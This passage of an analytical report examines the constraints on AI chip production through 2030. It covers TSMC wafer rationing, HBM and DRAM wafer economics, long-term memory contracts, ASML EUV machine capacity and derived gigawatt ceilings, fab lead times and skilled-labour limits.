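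N2 should ease the shortage sooner, because each phone processor that moves to it frees N3 wafers for accelerators. TSMC began high-volume production of N2 in late 2025, and the process rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. In April, TSMC expected N2 capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). By October, it expected annual capacity to more than double in 2027. But N2 is also in short supply, and accelerator designers are starting to want it, so phone makers may have to compete with them again.

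### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

In most markets a shortage pushes up the price until some buyers drop out, but TSMC has chosen not to raise its prices that far. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much but that his customers couldn't survive it. On the same call, an analyst put demand for N3 and newer processes at 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". A 15% price rise is unlikely to close a gap that large, so TSMC has to ration its wafers.

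Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among its customers and say that it clearly favours AI over consumer electronics. Accelerators have large dies and need complicated packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI has also produced most of TSMC's recent growth, and AI companies have multi-year computing commitments, while the phone and PC markets are saturated.

AI chip designers that ordered early have had a large advantage. Nvidia reserved wafers before its rivals, as it did substrates, according to TrendForce. Patel made the same point in a March 2026 interview and described Google as getting squeezed. Designers' shares of capacity can change, however. Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September, but that Amazon had obtained more N3 wafers after sending more AI chip designs for production.

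Software agents need more CPU time than chatbots do, and nearly all designers of data-centre CPUs are TSMC customers. Wei said TSMC works with its customers to balance CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Some wafers that could have become accelerators will therefore become CPUs, so counting all AI wafers as GPUs would make a forecast too high.

Phone and PC makers are the main losers. Those that can't get enough N3 wafers can keep selling an older processor for longer or redesign the next one for N2. Apple is better placed than most because it is one of TSMC's largest customers. Carmakers have little bargaining power, since automotive chips bring in only about 4% of TSMC's revenue. AI designers who ordered late also lose. World N3 output could grow by a third in a year when one company's allocation barely changes, so the total can mislead them about their own supply.

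### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

Only Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC in the most advanced processes, and TrendForce considers both behind at 3 nanometres. Changing supplier is also slow. Wei told analysts that it "takes about five years" for a customer to learn a new manufacturer's technology, try it out on test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. Wei has an interest in keeping customers, and a designer that already works with Samsung could move faster. But a chip designed for N3 needs at least a substantial redesign for another manufacturer's process, so neither Samsung nor Intel can relieve a shortage within a few months.

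Samsung is the further along of the two as a supplier of AI chips. It has won a share of the work on Tesla's next car chips, alongside TSMC, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. In October it had an agreement with Broadcom, which helps to design Google's TPUs, and was going ahead with a second fab in Taylor, Texas, according to 고 (2026) in *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격*. By December, Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

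Samsung doesn't have much idle capacity to offer them. It expects demand for its 8-nanometre and newer processes to far exceed capacity in 2027, with its lines running at more than 100% (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). Its first Taylor fab is due to start operating that year, and Samsung plans to mass-produce a large customer's new 2-nanometre chip in the second half. It should win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, but these are chip designs, and most will take a year or more to reach volume production.

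The number of working chips this capacity produces will depend on yield. At a 50% yield, Samsung would need 1.5 times as many wafers as a competitor with a 75% yield to supply the same number of chips. Samsung told investors in October that it was still working to stabilise its 2-nanometre yield. Until that yield is stable, a forecaster should adjust Samsung's wafer count downward before adding it to TSMC's.

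There is less evidence that Intel will make a significant number of accelerator wafers in 2027, and it would be premature to count on it. Intel has the backing of the US government, and Chiam and colleagues think companies could earn political goodwill by placing orders there. But its clearest contribution to AI chips so far is EMIB packaging, which helps to finish dies that TSMC has made.

A newcomer might add capacity later. Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, aims to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk calls this schedule uncertain. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the project's capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it used, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. By late October, they had announced no agreement.

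## Memory: how AI demand takes DRAM from everything else

When a memory manufacturer makes more HBM for accelerators, it has fewer wafers left for the DRAM in phones, PCs and cars, and it gives up far more ordinary memory than it gains in HBM. The choices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron largely determine who gets memory, because the three companies took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

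### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

To make HBM, the manufacturer starts with DRAM wafers whose dies leave room for vertical connections. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias. It also grinds the wafers thinner than a sheet of paper. It then stacks, packages and tests the dies, as Centrum.cz's *Hynix s výrobou HBM4 v dohledné době nezačne* describes. Stacks have 8 to 16 layers. A 16-layer stack of HBM4, the current generation, holds 48 gigabytes, or 3 per layer, so a 12-layer stack holds 36. The next version, HBM4E, holds 4 gigabytes per layer, according to MegaObzor's *Память HBM4E от Samsung успешно протестирована в видеокартах NVIDIA серии Rubin Ultra*.

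A base die sits under the DRAM dies and passes data between them and the accelerator. The three manufacturers make it in different ways (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies*). Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre logic process, and MegaObzor reports that base dies for HBM4E take up half of that line's capacity. Making more HBM therefore leaves fewer logic wafers for Samsung's other customers.

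Small failure rates compound as more layers are stacked. If each layer has a 98% chance of bonding properly, 85% of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks.

Published HBM4 yields are hard to compare because they may not count the same losses. *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조) reports that SK Hynix's cumulative yield had reached the mid-60s percent range by November 2026. Cumulative yield covers every step from the DRAM wafer to the final test, so if 85% of dies are good and then 77% of stacks are good, the cumulative yield is 65%. *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) puts Samsung's yield close to 80% in August. If both figures measured the same thing, Samsung would get 23% more finished stacks from the same material. But SK Hynix told investors in October that its yields were among the industry's best for both dies and stacks,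 so Samsung's figure probably leaves out some losses.

Accounts of Micron's progress on HBM4 also differ. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that Micron was behind its rivals in HBM4, for which Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits per second on each connection. Micron says that it began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin systems that month and that yields have improved faster than it expected, according to S&P Global (2026).

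### Why HBM takes so much wafer area

Chiam and colleagues estimate that one bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as one bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with HBM4E. Micron also says the ratio is above three and rising. HBM uses more wafer capacity because its vias and wide connections take up space that could have held memory cells, and because every failed stack wastes good dies. Newer generations also need faster dies, which are harder to make at a good yield. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* reports that Samsung told investors HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, will also have larger dies and more wiring steps.

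HBM's share of the world's DRAM wafers follows from a few of SemiAnalysis's other numbers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM in 2026. They put this at about 7% of total DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand, which gives:

**total demand = 27,690 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 396,000 million gigabits**

**HBM demand = 27,690 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 34,600 million gigabits, or about 9% of the total**

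HBM takes about 22% of all DRAM wafer area if each bit uses three times as much area as a bit of other DRAM, and about 28% if it uses four times as much. Both shares are derived estimates that assume manufacturers met all the demand. The lower one probably fits 2026 better, because HBM4 was due to become SK Hynix's main HBM product only in the fourth quarter.

If manufacturers moved another 5% of the world's DRAM wafers to HBM, then at the same three-to-one ratio, HBM output would rise by about 22%, ordinary DRAM output would fall by about 6%, and the total number of bits would drop by 4%. Such shifts help explain why DRAM supply has grown so slowly. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 4% higher than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

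AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. Each CPU serves two Rubin GPUs, so that is 768 gigabytes per GPU. Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 864 to 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The CPU's memory therefore takes two-thirds to nine-tenths as much wafer area as the HBM, and a forecast that counts only HBM will miss a large part of AI's demand for DRAM.

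### How ordinary DRAM became the better business

HBM used to pay better. In the second quarter of 2025, a bit of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, cost more than four times as much as a bit of DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). To see which product brings in more from a wafer, a manufacturer can divide the price ratio by the area ratio:

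**relative revenue per wafer = HBM price per bit ÷ ordinary DRAM price per bit ÷ area ratio**

When HBM sold for four times as much per bit as DDR5 and took up three times the wafer area, an HBM wafer brought in about a third more revenue than a DDR5 wafer. The difference in profit was smaller because HBM also costs more to stack and test.

Cloud companies then began buying large amounts of memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce had first predicted a rise of 8% to 13% for that quarter, then raised its forecast to 18% to 23% at the end of October. It expected prices to rise another 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026.

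HBM prices moved much less because manufacturers had agreed on them in advance. Micron, for example, had allocated its whole 2026 supply by the end of 2025. By March 2026, profit margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or passed those on HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that HBM was selling at nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM by the middle of the year. At equal prices per bit, a wafer of HBM earns about a third as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

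HBM buyers have had to offer higher prices to keep those wafers. SK Hynix says its 2027 prices will reflect HBM4's higher value and narrow the price gap with conventional DRAM, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost \$3 to \$5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

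Even that may not make HBM the more lucrative use of a wafer. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was \$192.6 billion. Dividing it by a quarter of SemiAnalysis's annual demand figure gives an average price of about \$1.95 per gigabit for all DRAM. To earn as much per wafer, HBM4 would have to sell for roughly \$5.85 per gigabit if each gigabit uses three times as much wafer capacity, or \$7.80 if it uses four times as much. The calculation is rough because the average includes HBM itself and quarterly shipments vary. But it suggests that manufacturers are expanding HBM for other reasons too, probably including their position with Nvidia and the other accelerator designers once ordinary DRAM becomes cheaper.

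### Memory's share of accelerator cost

Memory's share of accelerator cost was growing before most of these price rises. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if memory costs were at one end of Epoch AI's range and all other costs were at the opposite end. HBM accounted for about \$20 billion of the \$30 billion increase in annual component spending between 2024 and 2025.

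Much of the increase probably came from designers putting more memory in each chip. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell. If the price of HBM doubled from its late-2025 level and nothing else changed, memory's share of component cost would rise to 77%, and an accelerator's components would cost 63% more.

### Prices at the end of 2026

Prices were still rising in the last quarter of 2026, but more slowly. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% that quarter, or 15% to 20% with HBM included. For 2027, it forecast increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two. Together, these increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

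In late November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost \$60.83 on the spot market, where buyers without contracts get their memory, and the price was still rising slightly. The price of an 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 had fallen about 7% in three weeks, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам'ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*. TrendForce had lowered its forecast for 2027 contract prices because buyers were becoming more cautious and Chinese cloud companies had cut some server orders. This was an early sign of weaker demand, but demand still exceeded supply.

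### Contracts that run for years

Buyers used to sign memory contracts for about a year. Many now commit for five years, which gives them a claim on future output and manufacturers more confidence to build. SK Hynix (2026) has signed such agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range. The company also says it has effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation, so it is weaker evidence than the signed contracts.

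Samsung has agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It wants long-term contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity through 2030, according to The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit*. Its contract customers now include carmakers as well as data-centre operators.

Micron's agreements, for example, divide the risk in several ways. Some set a minimum and a maximum price, some fix the price, and others commit the customer only to a volume. They also include take-or-pay clauses, which require customers to pay for memory whether or not they take delivery. The first 26 agreements brought \$32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*.

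Price ceilings, which TrendForce estimates apply to nearly half of all DRAM purchases, also slow the rise in average prices. A slower rise in contract prices is therefore weak evidence that the shortage is ending. Buyers without contracts have to compete for the output that contracts don't cover.

### Why manufacturers expanded late

The manufacturers had just been through a glut. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year, and the company cut investment and wafer production, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit* reports that SK Hynix made an operating loss of 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it made 83.3 trillion won.

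Prices recovered slowly at first. Micron's average price rose by slightly more than 10% in 2024 and by a little over 40% in 2025. Combined with the earlier fall, these rises put its 2025 average roughly 10% to 20% below the 2022 level, even though it was selling more expensive HBM by then. The average did not jump until the 2026 financial year, when it rose by about 180%. A manufacturer looking at its own prices therefore had little reason to start a large DRAM fab before late 2025, and a fab started then could not add to supply in 2026.

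Manufacturers are still guarding against another glut. SK Hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but will open the cleanrooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Micron is doing something similar. Construction made up about a third of its capital spending in 2026 and should approach half in 2027, and the company will add machines when customers need them. An empty shell shortens the wait for new capacity without committing the company to the full cost. A fab's opening date is therefore a poor guide to how many wafers it will produce in its first year.

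### When new capacity arrives

| Manufacturer | New capacity | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First phase of the Yongin site, South Korea | 2027 |
| Micron | First new Idaho fab, and Tongluo in Taiwan | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Second new Idaho fab, and Japan | Mid-2028 |
| Samsung | Possible new fabs in South Korea and the United States | No date announced |
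| CXMT | Shanghai fab | Volume production in 2027 |

In September 2025, Micron expected its first Idaho fab to produce its first wafers in the second half of 2027 and its second to add capacity only after 2028. It has since brought those plans forward, but still expects supply to grow by only a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, and its new fabs will increase output gradually. SK Hynix forecasts that DRAM demand will grow by about 25% in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). At those rates, the shortage would not shrink in 2027.

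Samsung is spending 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026, 62% more than the year before, and plans another increase in 2027, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). That budget also pays for logic and storage chips, so only part of it goes to DRAM. SK Hynix's managers said in October that, across the industry, more fabs don't bring a proportional increase in bits, because HBM needs more wafers per bit and finer processes now add fewer bits than they used to.

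China's CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM manufacturer, is growing faster. It plans to expand from about 320,000 wafers a month to more than 420,000 within a year and 600,000 by the end of 2028, according to World Journal's *長鑫加速推進全產品線產能擴張 DRAM產能拚增三成*. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world total.

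These wafers will add little to HBM supply directly. CXMT has no EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT's HBM3E is still in risk production, an early run before the manufacturer has fully qualified the process. But if Chinese phone and PC makers buy more of their ordinary DRAM from CXMT, the other three DRAM makers can use more of their wafers for AI. A forecaster should count CXMT in total DRAM supply but not in near-term HBM supply.

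### Could weak phone and PC sales free enough memory?

Until the new fabs open, extra memory for AI has to come mostly from other buyers. High memory prices make phones and PCs more expensive, so people buy fewer of them, which frees some DRAM. In SemiAnalysis's 25% scenario, the freed DRAM equals nearly 80% of a year's HBM demand, measured in bits, but the wafers used to make it would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM.

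| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed (million gigabits) | Possible extra HBM, as a share of 2026 demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 40–53% |

The middle column comes from Chiam and colleagues, and the last column is the middle column divided by area ratios of four and three. Even the 50% scenario would not satisfy SK Hynix's customers, who are asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company can supply. Some may be asking for more than they need in the hope of getting a larger allocation, but the gap is wide. Manufacturers would also need enough stacking and testing equipment to turn the extra wafers into HBM.

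Manufacturers had already included much of the reserve in their plans. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15% and thought manufacturers had allowed for this when they allocated capacity. TechRadar reports a drop of about 20% in phone and PC shipments. That is 5 to 10 percentage points more than planned, and would free enough capacity to make 4% to 11% more HBM if manufacturers used all of it for that.

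Servers have absorbed much of the freed capacity. According to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, phone production was still shrinking in the fourth quarter, yet phone makers couldn't get all the memory they wanted because manufacturers kept moving capacity to servers. PC makers kept buying despite weak sales because they expected supply to stay tight in 2027. Weak consumer sales have therefore helped AI companies but haven't ended the shortage.

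### Using less memory in each accelerator

Accelerator designers can also stretch the memory supply by putting less on each chip. Nvidia is considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, but the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more GPUs. The memory would cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit in 2027 because each base die would support fewer layers.

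An 8-layer HBM4E stack holds 32 gigabytes, only 11% less than the 12-layer HBM4 stacks Rubin currently uses. However, N3 wafers and CoWoS are scarce too, so GPU production would probably rise by much less than 50%. A forecast that assumes a fixed amount of memory per accelerator could still understate how many accelerators the industry can make in a shortage and overstate how many users each can serve.

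## Lithography machines, factories and skilled workers: what sets the pace to 2030

TSMC and the memory makers are expanding at the same time, and their new fabs all need EUV lithography machines from ASML. SemiAnalysis founder Patel expects these machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He thinks the industry could fix earlier shortages of packaging, power and data centres fairly quickly because those supply chains are much simpler.

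### What an EUV machine does

EUV machines can print finer patterns than other lithography machines because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print the coarser layers of advanced chips mostly use 193-nanometre light.

To make EUV light, the machine releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one with a series of laser pulses. The first pulses spread the droplet out, and the last heats it until it gives off the light. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine focuses it with curved mirrors instead of lenses. The light scans the pattern from a mask onto one section of the wafer while the mask and wafer move in opposite directions. Patel puts their accelerations at nine times gravity. The machine repeats the scan dozens of times to cover the wafer. Each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

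A pass is one trip of a wafer through the machine. According to Patel, an N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, and 20 of them need EUV.

DRAM needs fewer EUV passes, but the number is rising. Manufacturers can print fine patterns with DUV light by splitting one layer into several exposures (multi-patterning). ASML's managers told investors in July that DRAM makers are increasingly replacing multi-patterning with a single EUV exposure, which costs less (StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. The memory makers are therefore competing with TSMC for the same machines, and a fab that gets fewer machines than planned will produce fewer wafers, however large its cleanroom.

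### Why ASML can't simply build more

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it depends on suppliers that also have no competitors. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the high-power lasers, both in Germany. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and an ASML site in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask.

Mirror production is probably the hardest part to expand. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes nearly 1,200. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect or an error in its curvature can spoil the image. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and their skills take a long time to learn. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planes and reassembles it there.

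The suppliers have been as cautious as TSMC and the memory makers. Patel says few of them believe AI developers' demand forecasts. Some investors have doubts too. The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out* quotes Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, who expects investors to start asking about a downturn from 2029.

Even so, ASML has raised its plans several times in 2026. In April, it expected to make at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and began looking into a further 30% increase for 2028.

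| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under investigation in July; ASML now wants to exceed it |

In October, ASML said that even these increases would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. It recorded sales of 17 EUV machines in the third quarter for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Customers had nearly filled the 2027 order book by July and had ordered many machines for 2028. Some now want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, though their interest is weaker evidence of demand than signed orders would be.

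Patel said in March that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. ASML may now pass that level in 2028. His forecast was reasonable when he made it, but a supplier's plans can change a lot in a few months once customers commit. A forecast for 2030 should therefore give a range for ASML's output.

ASML can make the planned increases without new cleanrooms. It is rearranging its existing buildings, and *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that it is also shortening the time it takes to build each machine. ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September, but the first phase will not be complete until 2029 (CNA, 2026), so machines built there will add little to the number of chips made before 2030.

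### Faster machines and upgrades

Customers can also get more wafers out of each machine. ASML raised the rated speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in early 2026. The next model, due in early 2027, should process 260. ASML (2026) expects a more powerful light source to raise the speed to 330 by 2031.

Upgrading installed machines adds capacity sooner than ordering new ones. Many upgrades are mainly software, so the fab hardly has to stop the machine, and ASML (2026) describes the gain in output as instant. If upgrades made 300 installed machines 5% faster, the effect would equal 15 extra machines, nearly a quarter of ASML's output in 2026. The upgrades would also need no extra cleanroom space, which TSMC in particular is short of. But the fab produces more chips only if its other steps, such as etching and deposition, can keep up with the faster lithography.

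High-NA, a newer type of machine, prints finer detail and costs about \$400 million. ASML says customers have reported that one High-NA mask can replace three standard EUV masks for some layers, which would free standard machines for other work. Intel already uses High-NA in production, and Samsung plans to introduce it for DRAM in 2028. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 or 2031, so High-NA will probably have only a small effect on AI chips this decade.

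### From machines to gigawatts

Patel estimates how many gigawatts of data-centre capacity EUV machines can support. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the 5-nanometre family and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The N3 wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total. Patel puts the total for all three kinds at roughly 2 million, which leaves about 900,000 for the other two, or around five per DRAM wafer.

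He then assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

**passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000**

**machines per gigawatt per year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4**

Patel rounds this to three and a half. The industry already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026, and he expects about 700 by the end of the decade:

**700 machines ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year**

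This would require using every EUV machine in the world for AI, and Patel says that won't happen. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. AI's current share of the machines can be roughly estimated from his figures. In March he said the United States would add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 machines, or about a quarter of those installed. The true share could be somewhat different, since other countries are also adding capacity and most of the chips installed in 2026 are older than Rubin.

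The figure of 700 is also too high for production in 2030, because it includes machines that will only just have arrived. About 590 machines would be available for the whole of 2030 if ASML follows its plan until 2028 and then stays at 110 machines a year. This assumes that a machine has to ship by mid-2029 to work for the full year, and that none retire.

| Share of EUV capacity used for AI | New AI capacity in 2030 with 590 machines | With Patel's 700 machines |
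|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42 GW | 50 GW |
| 50% | 84 GW | 100 GW |
| 75% | 126 GW | 150 GW |
| 100% | 169 GW | 200 GW |

The share of capacity that goes to AI matters much more than the exact number of machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take 26% of the capacity in Patel's calculation and 31% with 590 machines. If AI's total share stayed at a quarter, it would not be enough for OpenAI alone.

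Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, applies Patel's ratio to several years of production. It calculates that EUV machines could produce enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031, or 390 to 430 if half of their capacity went to AI. It forecasts that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. Adding those 340 gigawatts would take an average of about 40% of EUV capacity over the period. That is well above AI's present share, but possible if AI companies keep outbidding other buyers.

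These results are upper limits because they leave out cleanroom space, HBM and packaging, any of which could hold production below them. A forecaster should calculate separate limits for EUV, packaging, logic and memory, and use the lowest.

The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year depends heavily on the assumed speed. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is less than a third of the 230 at which ASML rates its current model. Part of the gap arises because many installed machines are older and slower, and some layers need more light than ASML assumes in its rating. Patel also ignored future improvements for simplicity. If every machine achieved 230 wafers an hour, each gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could support more than 600 gigawatts a year. That is unrealistic, but even an average of 100 wafers an hour would raise the ceiling by a third.

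Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by making AI chips on older processes. Patel's interviewer suggested using 7-nanometre fabs, which can print chips with DUV light. Chinese manufacturers already do this because export controls stop them from buying EUV machines, and Patel's ceiling excludes their output. Patel agrees that other chipmakers might follow if computing power became valuable enough, but he thinks it unlikely on a large scale. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so a model has to be spread over more chips. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second but between chips at only about one, and moving it takes time and energy. The loss in performance is therefore greater than a comparison of arithmetic speeds suggests.

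### How long machines and factories take

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a customer orders it, or later if the order book is full. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who works on AI at a Samsung fab in the United States, gives four to five months for assembly and seven to nine months for assembly plus set-up in the customer's fab.

A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine in December 2026 will probably receive it in 2028, because customers have already booked nearly all of the 2027 output. Setting up the machine will take several months, and the first wafers will need several more to pass through the fab, so the accelerators may not reach a data centre until 2029. Apart from upgrades, orders already placed therefore largely determine how much EUV capacity AI can use until the end of 2028.

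Estimates of how long a fab takes differ because they start and stop at different points. Patel gives two to three years for construction. The Samsung engineer gives 18 to 38 months, with American sites slower than Taiwanese ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for the plant as a whole. At TSMC's first fab in Arizona, a typical case, construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024.

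| Way to add capacity | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software upgrade for an installed machine | Almost immediate | ASML |
| Data centre, for comparison | Less than a year | Patel |
| New EUV machine, from order to delivery | More than a year | Jacob |
| New fab, construction only | 18–38 months | Samsung engineer |
| New fab, complete | 3–5 years | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

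Some projects take longer for commercial reasons. Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for a new fab in 2021 and first aimed to start production in 2024. It then struggled to find customers, and the fab is now due to start operating in 2027. TSMC's additional N3 fab in Tainan, by contrast, is due to start volume production less than two years after its announcement, probably because TSMC had already done much of the preparation. A forecaster who adds three to five years to every announcement date will therefore expect some new wafers later than they arrive.

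Converting an existing fab, as TSMC is doing with some of its 5-nanometre lines, is quicker because the building, power supply and cleanroom are already there, but it raises total output much less than N3 output.

These delays matter more as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to lead times. Haubert's *The Binding Constraint* (2026) reports that the research firm Enverus recommends checking five signals each quarter to spot changes early, including EUV orders and how fully packaging lines are used.

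### Skilled workers

Even if Zeiss had the money for a second mirror factory, it would still have to find people who can make the mirrors. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt looked for limits on chip manufacturing over the next decade and identified skilled labour as the bottleneck. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone was unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They think this makes some scenarios of very rapid AI progress less likely, but that production can still expand significantly.

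The bound is far too high to be useful in an ordinary forecast. Suppose that the industry had built 200 gigawatts of accelerators every year from 2026 to 2034, which is the most that Patel thinks EUV machines could support even in 2030. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that would be 630 million GPUs. If each were ten times as fast as an H100, and all of them ran at peak speed for the whole nine years, they would perform:

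**630 million × 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second × 284 million seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10³³ FLOP**

This deliberately generous total is still nearly 300 times smaller than 10³⁶. Chips will improve by 2034, but hardly enough to close the gap. The work of Negele and colleagues is therefore evidence against only the most extreme growth, and it doesn't show that a lack of workers will limit production in 2028 or 2030.

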